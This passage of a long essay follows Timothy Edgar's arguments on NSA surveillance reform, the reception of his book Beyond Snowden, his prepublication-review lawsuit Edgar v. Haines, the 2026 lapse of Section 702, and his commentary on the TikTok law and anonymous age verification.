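In June 2015, a month after the appeals court ruled against the telephone programme, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 without relying on cryptography. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific term, such as a telephone number. It could also get the records of people up to two steps away from the target. The NSA stopped using this system in 2019, after companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive.

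### A judge for spying abroad

After the telephone programme ended, civil liberties groups turned to Section 702, which was due to expire at the end of 2017. Edgar thought they had chosen the wrong target. In *Go Big, Go Global* (Edgar, 2016), his summary of a paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he wrote that the trouble with Section 702 was "what it doesn't do". It provides judicial oversight of surveillance inside the United States, but most of what the NSA does takes place elsewhere under Executive Order 12333. He argued that bringing that work under FISA would do more for civil liberties than any specific change to Section 702.

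Edgar wanted Congress to put all NSA surveillance before the FISA court, except for tactical military intelligence. As under Section 702, the court would review whole programmes and their rules instead of individual targets.

He also proposed limiting surveillance of the citizens of other democracies to terrorism and other specific security threats, provided that their governments agreed to do the same and adopted credible ways to enforce it. He already doubted that European governments followed their own standards. In October 2015, the European Union's highest court had struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. Edgar told an audience at BU Law that no EU country restricted its intelligence services as much as the United States did, and that none met the principles in the ruling.

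The last part of Edgar's plan was for Congress to state explicitly that people could challenge NSA surveillance in ordinary federal courts. In 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications, which secrecy makes almost impossible to prove. Edgar hoped that, with such a law, a later Supreme Court would be more willing to let such cases proceed.

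People who put security first had reasons to resist these reforms. Stewart Baker (2013), the NSA's general counsel in the early 1990s, argued against privacy concessions to foreigners in his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *Potential Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. A country that restrains its surveillance while its rivals do not may know less than they do. Requiring judges' approval could also slow the work down. Nakashima (2014) reported in *Official* that Robert Litt, ODNI's general counsel, said in 2014 that the NSA searched its stored communications for information about Americans too often for a court to approve each search.

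Edgar anticipated much of this in his plan, which would offer the limits only to democracies that reciprocate. In his book he called it foolish to rely on similar promises from adversaries. A court that approves a programme's rules in advance doesn't have to approve thousands of searches, and Section 702 had shown that such review could work. He predicted a modest effect on the NSA's operations.

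That prediction makes the plan easier to accept, but it also raises the question of how much a judge would add. Under Section 702 the government needs a company's help, and the company can object in court. When the NSA taps a cable abroad by itself, nobody outside the government knows enough to object, so the judge would depend almost entirely on what the NSA reported. Even so, the court has acted on such reports, as Judge Walton did over the telephone records in 2009.

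### *Beyond Snowden* and its critics

*Beyond Snowden*, published in August 2017, combined these arguments with a history of the programmes and about a dozen recommendations. Edgar wanted FISA judges to have their own technologists, because a court set up to review wiretaps was poorly equipped to judge complex programmes. He also wanted Congress to require the NSA to use encrypted search where practical. The book won the 2018 Roy C. Palmer Civil Liberties Prize from Chicago-Kent College of Law, according to Brookings.

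The most thorough criticism came from the Lawfare reviewer who had questioned Edgar's defence of incidental collection. The reviewer admired his account of the dangers but called his remedies "fairly weak sauce". Most of them would strengthen oversight but leave the rules about whom the NSA may target largely unchanged. Congress was then debating whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans, and the reviewer found no discussion of that question in the book.

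Edgar had said in the book that he was writing about long-term reform, not offering a plan for the coming months. As the reviewer saw, this is a weak answer, because who may be a target and what happens to Americans' messages afterwards are long-term questions too. Edgar did write in his Hoover summary that limits on these "backdoor searches" would be "welcome", but he didn't specify them there, and he plainly thought overseas collection mattered more.

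Other reviewers read the book as a defence of the system. Bob Duffy, in the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, called it a "reasoned realpolitik defense of mass collection", though one that admitted the potential for abuse. That description is about half right, because Edgar regarded the NSA's programmes as a profound threat to privacy. In 2014 he had written that bulk collection should continue only where no viable alternative existed and its value justified the danger. But he believed that democracies could keep mass surveillance if they controlled it properly. He had told the BU audience that governments would find a way to conduct surveillance even if they had to stretch the law. If so, a permissive law with judicial oversight may protect people better than a ban that officials secretly evade.

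Kirkus Reviews found the argument hard to follow in places and blamed this partly on government secrecy, which kept Edgar from giving concrete examples.

### Warnings about the president

All of Edgar's safeguards inside the executive branch depend on officials who want to follow the rules. Snowden warned in 2013 of "turnkey tyranny", meaning that a future leader could switch the surveillance system to new purposes. Edgar took up the phrase in a commentary for The Century Foundation nine days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. He wrote that the reforms since 2013 had not made the NSA "tyrant-proof". Earlier presidents had abused surveillance, he wrote, but Trump was the first to promise it openly, having said of Muslim Americans, "I want surveillance of these people."

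Edgar asked Obama to use the remaining two months to make abuse harder. He wanted Obama to:

- remind intelligence staff that they must refuse orders that violate the Constitution, and that existing directives bind them until a president formally revokes them;
- fill vacant oversight jobs, if necessary by appointing people while Congress was away;
- release more about collection under Executive Order 12333, and stop using secrecy to get lawsuits dismissed where it was no longer justified;
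- pardon Snowden and shorten the sentence of Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who had given documents to WikiLeaks.

Edgar favoured pardoning Snowden because the leaks had produced the biggest surveillance reforms since the 1970s, though he also called Snowden's presence in Moscow a gift to Vladimir Putin. Techdirt's *Stopping Turnkey Tyranny* (2016) judged the steps "fairly limited" and doubted that Obama would take any of them. Obama did commute Manning's sentence in January 2017, but did not pardon Snowden.

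Trump left Presidential Policy Directive 28 in force throughout his first term, so Edgar was right that such directives tend to survive a change of president. In January 2018 Trump signed a six-year renewal of Section 702. Edgar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an article he published that April, "The President Cries 'Witch Hunt,' But Ignores Surveillance Reform". The title suggests he thought that a president who complained so loudly about investigators should have taken more interest in limiting their powers.

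Trump's second term has tested the safeguards harder. In January 2025 he removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with too few members to function normally. In June 2026 he named Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in an article carried by Techdirt that Pulte had used private mortgage data to accuse several of Trump's opponents of fraud. Those accused denied wrongdoing. None of this shows that anyone used NSA surveillance against them, but Pulte's appointment is the kind Edgar had in mind when he wrote that oversight still relied on officials' good faith.

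### Section 702 at the end of 2026

Pulte's appointment came ten days before Section 702 was due to expire. Congress had last renewed it in 2024, for two years, and later extended the deadline to June 12, 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats refused to extend the law after Trump chose Pulte. Members of both parties helped defeat a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the law lapsed.

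The surveillance continues under existing court orders, which allow collection until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Pulte led ODNI only briefly, and some Democrats have since returned to supporting renewal. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a Republican senator's plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until 2027. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without major reforms, and many of them want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Congress had not decided on renewal by late November.

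Some of what Edgar wanted has become law. The 2015 Act ended bulk collection under Section 215 and let the FISA court call on outside lawyers and technical experts, though it did not give judges the permanent technical staff he later proposed. In 2024 Congress banned "about" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that merely mentioned a target's e-mail address or phone number. Edgar had called for reform of that practice in 2016, and the NSA had stopped it in 2017. The 2024 law also barred most FBI searches of Section 702 data made only to find evidence of a crime, but a warrant requirement failed in the House on a tied vote.

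His idea of reciprocal limits has advanced only by presidential order. In 2022 President Biden replaced most of Directive 28 with an order that lets people in approved countries complain about American surveillance to a special review body. To be approved, a country must have appropriate safeguards for Americans' data in its own intelligence work. A later president can revoke the order, a weakness Edgar wanted legislation to fix. Congress has not required encrypted search or made it easier to sue the NSA. Surveillance under Executive Order 12333 still needs the FISA court's approval only if it targets an American.

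## What has Edgar taught and argued since he left government?

Edgar was teaching well before he left government. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he taught intelligence officers a course on the government's privacy and civil liberties offices at CIA University, the agency's school, between 2006 and 2009. In 2012 and 2013, as an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's law school, he led a seminar on cyber conflict and internet freedom for lawyers taking a further degree in national security or human rights.

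In 2013 Edgar became a visiting fellow at Brown's Watson Institute, a centre for international and public affairs. His courses there included "After Snowden", on spying in international relations, and one on who governs the internet. During 2014 and 2015 he held a fellowship at a computing institute at Boston University, where he taught cybersecurity and privacy to computer science and international relations students together. Brown made him a senior fellow in 2015. He has been a lecturer on law at Harvard since 2019, teaching a seminar on the legal problems that cyberattacks and defences against them create in fields from international to criminal law. Harvard Law School lists him as a lecturer for spring 2027.

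Edgar is now a professor of the practice at Brown, a title usually given to people who come to a university from another profession. He holds it in the computer science department, which is less common for a lawyer.

### Law for engineers

The course closest to his own career is "Computers, Freedom and Privacy", which covers past and present disputes over technology and civil liberties. He has taught it at Brown as both a small seminar and a lecture course, and it also counts towards degrees in international relations and public policy. A long-running conference has the same name. Edgar spoke there about no-fly lists in 2007, as a government official, and about the Prism programme on June 24, 2013, less than three weeks after the first Snowden story.

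Edgar has worked on two cybersecurity master's programmes at Brown, which is why accounts of when the degree began seem to conflict. He dates his job as academic director for law and policy of the Executive Master in Cybersecurity to 2015, and Polhemus (2017), in *Tim Edgar Publishes A New Book*, still gave his title as academic director. The Watson Institute's *Timothy Edgar* credits him with helping to start an online master's degree, launched in 2020.

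The online degree combines technology, law and policy, as did Edgar's course in the executive programme. The combination is useful, for example, when hackers break into a company. An engineer can work out what they took, but the law determines whom the company must tell and whether it may break into the hackers' servers in return. A lawyer can't advise on either question without understanding what the engineer found.

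Edgar had seen the same problem in government. In the autumn of 2006, a few months into his job at ODNI, he took part in workshops on privacy technology that brought together computer scientists and lawyers. In April 2013 he gave a talk subtitled "Why Aren't We Using These Crypto Tools?" at a cryptology workshop in New York. His later proposal for encrypted searches of telephone records needed people who understood both the mathematics and the surveillance statute.

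He also wrote for newspapers, where he sometimes disagreed with the ACLU, his former employer. In June 2016 he argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that suspected terrorists on the no-fly list should not be able to buy guns. The ACLU opposed using the list that way because it considered the list unreliable and unfair.

### Permission to publish

People who have worked with American secrets often have to show the government what they write before anyone else sees it, a process called prepublication review. ODNI's rule covers anything a current or former employee plans to publish that discusses ODNI, the intelligence agencies or national security. The duty lasts for life, and the form Edgar signed to get his clearance extends it to fiction that draws on certain secrets. He sent ODNI the syllabi for his courses at Georgetown and Brown while he was still an employee, and op-eds and blog posts after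 he left.

On October 10, 2016, he submitted the manuscript of *Beyond Snowden*. The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which opened his later lawsuit, describes the review that followed. ODNI passed the manuscript to the CIA and the NSA, and he could not reach the reviewers at either agency. On January 12, 2017, ODNI told him he could publish if he removed certain material. Some of it concerned events after he had left government, and some contained widely discussed facts that the government had perhaps never confirmed.

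The review took 94 days, about three times ODNI's 30-day target. Edgar disagreed with some of the cuts but did not contest them. He had already moved the book's publication from spring to autumn, partly because of the review, and feared that more delay would make it stale. He also expected to need the same reviewers again.

Edgar was bothered most by his concern for his relationship with the government. In 2019 he told The Brown Daily Herald (*Watson scholar sues federal government over freedom of speech*) that he had kept asking himself how to preserve it. "I shouldn't be thinking that way. That's censorship," he said. He had dropped some articles and written others differently.

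Edgar might have recovered some of the deleted text if he had appealed. Richard Immerman, a historian who had also worked at ODNI, appealed against the cuts to his history of the CIA and recovered about 80 per cent of the material, but the whole review took ten months.

### *Edgar v. Coats*

On April 2, 2019, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sued on behalf of Edgar, Immerman, former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, former Marine Corps officer Anuradha Bhagwati and former naval investigator Mark Fallon. The defendants were the heads of ODNI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Department. Edgar had lobbied Congress for the ACLU before leaving to join ODNI. The case was first called *Edgar v. Coats*, after Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, and became *Edgar v. Haines* when Avril Haines held the post.

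Some of the other plaintiffs fared worse than Edgar. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* reports that Fallon's book criticising the torture of prisoners came back after months with 113 redactions, many of information that was already public. Goodman waited 11 months for the CIA to review his memoir. Bhagwati did not know she was supposed to submit hers.

The lawyers also described how much the system had grown. The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015. In 1983 the head of its review board told Congress that the average review took 13 days, but a later draft report by the agency's inspector general projected that reviewing a book would take more than a year. The Defense Department's lifetime duty covered only people with access to the most sensitive intelligence in 1983, about 111,000 in all. By 2019 it covered all 2.9 million of the department's employees.

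The plaintiffs based their First Amendment claim on the law's especially strict treatment of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. They accepted that the government may protect real secrets, but argued that it could require advance review only from people entrusted with the most closely held secrets, and only for writing reasonably likely to contain them. They also wanted firm deadlines, reasons for each cut and quick court review. Their second claim was that the rules violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process because they were too vague for authors to know what to submit.

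Under the system his lawyers wanted, Edgar would probably still have had to submit *Beyond Snowden* for review, since he had held a top-secret clearance and the book was about the NSA. But the government would have had to meet a deadline and explain its cuts, and he could have challenged them in court. He told the student newspaper that he would want a second opinion on anything he thought might damage national security. That safeguard is limited, because an author can reveal a secret without recognising it.

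The Justice Department replied that the five had no standing to sue, since they all meant to keep writing about the government. It added that they had signed their secrecy agreements voluntarily and that anyone unhappy with a decision could appeal within the agency. The department also said that the reason for a required cut was always that the material was classified, and that explaining why it was classified might reveal more secrets.

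### Why the courts ruled against him

The main obstacle was *Snepp v. United States*, a 1980 Supreme Court decision. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book without submitting it for review, and the Court let the government take his profits without hearing oral argument. In a footnote, the Court called the CIA's agreement a "reasonable means" of protecting secrets, and lower courts have since used reasonableness as the test for such agreements.

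On April 16, 2020, a federal judge in Maryland dismissed Edgar's case. The judge accepted that the plaintiffs had standing, because they plausibly alleged that the rules made them censor themselves, but found that the rules met *Snepp*'s low threshold.

The federal appeals court for the region agreed unanimously on June 23, 2021. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), Judge Paul Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel, in which agencies review a great deal of writing but redact only the sensitive parts. An agency that asked only for writing that definitely contained secrets would miss the accidental disclosures that review exists to catch. He also thought the plaintiffs had largely given up their right to object when they signed the agreements, but he still considered their complaints about how the system worked.

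This is a good answer to the complaint that agencies ask to see too much, but a weaker one to the complaint about what they remove. Niemeyer defended cuts to public information by arguing that a former official who repeats a rumour can seem to confirm it. That makes sense for something Edgar could have learned at work. Niemeyer also applied the argument to events after an official has left, which is harder to justify, because Edgar left in 2013 and had no official knowledge of what happened in 2015. Niemeyer replied that the public might still think Edgar was confirming it.

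The plaintiffs weakened their argument about deadlines by challenging the whole system instead of particular redactions, because judges are reluctant to strike down a whole system. Niemeyer noted that the agencies had target dates, and said that a few late books could not make the rules unconstitutional in every case. An author who sued over one manuscript would avoid that difficulty. But the author would have to hold back the disputed passages during the lawsuit, and Edgar had accepted his cuts because he could not wait.

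The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in November 2021 to reconsider *Snepp*. Former national security officials, media organisations and the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway supported them. On May 23, 2022, the Court refused to hear the case, which left the appeals court's decision in place but did not endorse its reasoning. In *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Intelligence Agencies' Unconstitutional Censorship Systems*, the Knight First Amendment Institute called on President Biden to narrow the rules by executive order and on Congress to put the changes into law. In 2017 the congressional intelligence committees had told the Director of National Intelligence to write a common policy for all the agencies within 180 days, but there was still no such policy when Edgar sued nearly two years later.

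### TikTok

Edgar returned to the First Amendment in 2025, this time as a commentator. Congress had voted in 2024 to bar American companies from distributing or hosting the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. Lawmakers feared that China's government could access Americans' data or change what the app showed them.

In *Is TikTok's time nearly up*, Pazzanese (2025) interviewed Edgar for Harvard just after the Supreme Court heard the TikTok case. Edgar sided with TikTok. Even if the company had no First Amendment rights, he said, its 170 million American users obviously did. He therefore thought the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the Court's most demanding test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law.

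The government argued that it was regulating ownership, as it had long done with foreign owners of television and radio stations. Edgar answered that those limits came from a time when frequencies were scarce and officials had to choose who got them. The internet has no such shortage, so he compared TikTok to a foreign magazine. Americans were free to read foreign propaganda during the Cold War. He also thought the choice to sell was an illusion, because China would not let the app's recommendation algorithm leave the country.

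Edgar opposed the law, but he called both national security arguments strong, thought it reasonable for judges to defer to the government on whether the risk was real, and said he would bet on the government to win. His main objection was that there were better ways to deal with the danger than closing a platform. He had in mind Project Texas, TikTok's plan to keep Americans' data on U.S. servers run by the software company Oracle, under a binding agreement.

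According to Truth on the Market's *Are TikTok's Days Numbered?* (2024), however, officials had already considered TikTok's proposals and rejected them because some American data would still go to China and ByteDance would still control TikTok's American operations. If they were right, Project Texas was less restrictive than a sale but also less effective. Edgar's case depended on how far a technical arrangement could be trusted when ByteDance might be under pressure from the Chinese government, and he did not answer that objection in detail.

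The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It assumed that the law affected free speech but applied a less demanding test than Edgar wanted, because Congress was targeting foreign control rather than particular opinions. A law can pass that test even if a less restrictive law would have worked.

In a comment for Harvard Law School that summer, Edgar wrote that the Court had ignored Project Texas and put up the sort of firewall that authoritarian governments use. "Ignored" is too strong, since the Court mentioned the proposed security agreement and deferred to the government's judgement that it was not enough. The Court also relied mainly on the danger to Americans' data, while Edgar's summary stressed Chinese influence. His firewall comparison leaves out a difference found in the earlier appeals court ruling and cited in AEI's *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok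 Ban*: China's firewall blocks the content itself, whereas the American law would have allowed the same videos under another owner.

TikTok stopped working for American users late on January 18, as the University of Miami Law Review's *TikTok…the Clock is Running Out* recounts, but President Trump promised the next morning to delay enforcement. He kept delaying it for a year. In January 2026, ByteDance handed control of the American app to a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, retrains it on American data and stores it with Oracle.

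So Edgar was wrong that TikTok's only choice was to shut down, though he was right that China would not simply give up the algorithm. The arrangement also resembles the "beefed-up version of Project Texas" he had raised in his summer comment. He had thought the right safeguards could become a model for other platforms, including American ones.

### Proving your age without giving your name

The same comment discussed *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which six justices upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Edgar objected that many adults would give up lawful material rather than upload identification that somebody might sell, leak or hack. He proposed anonymous credentials, the idea behind the online identity strategy he had worked on at the White House 15 years earlier.

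Suppose a woman shows her driving licence once to an organisation that websites trust. The organisation puts a digitally signed credential containing her date of birth on her phone. When a website needs to check her age, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the website that she has a valid credential and is over 18 without revealing anything else. In a well-designed system, the organisation doesn't learn which websites she visits.

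This would remove much of the privacy risk, but somebody still has to check her licence at the start, and she could lend her phone to a teenager. The proposal also faced the same legal problem as Project Texas. In earlier cases about online pornography, the Court had applied strict scrutiny, under which a law could fail if there was a less restrictive way to protect children. In *Paxton* it applied a more lenient test, which did not require Texas to choose the most private method. Edgar's technical argument was therefore more useful to legislators than to courts, because legislators could write anonymous credentials into the next age-verification law.
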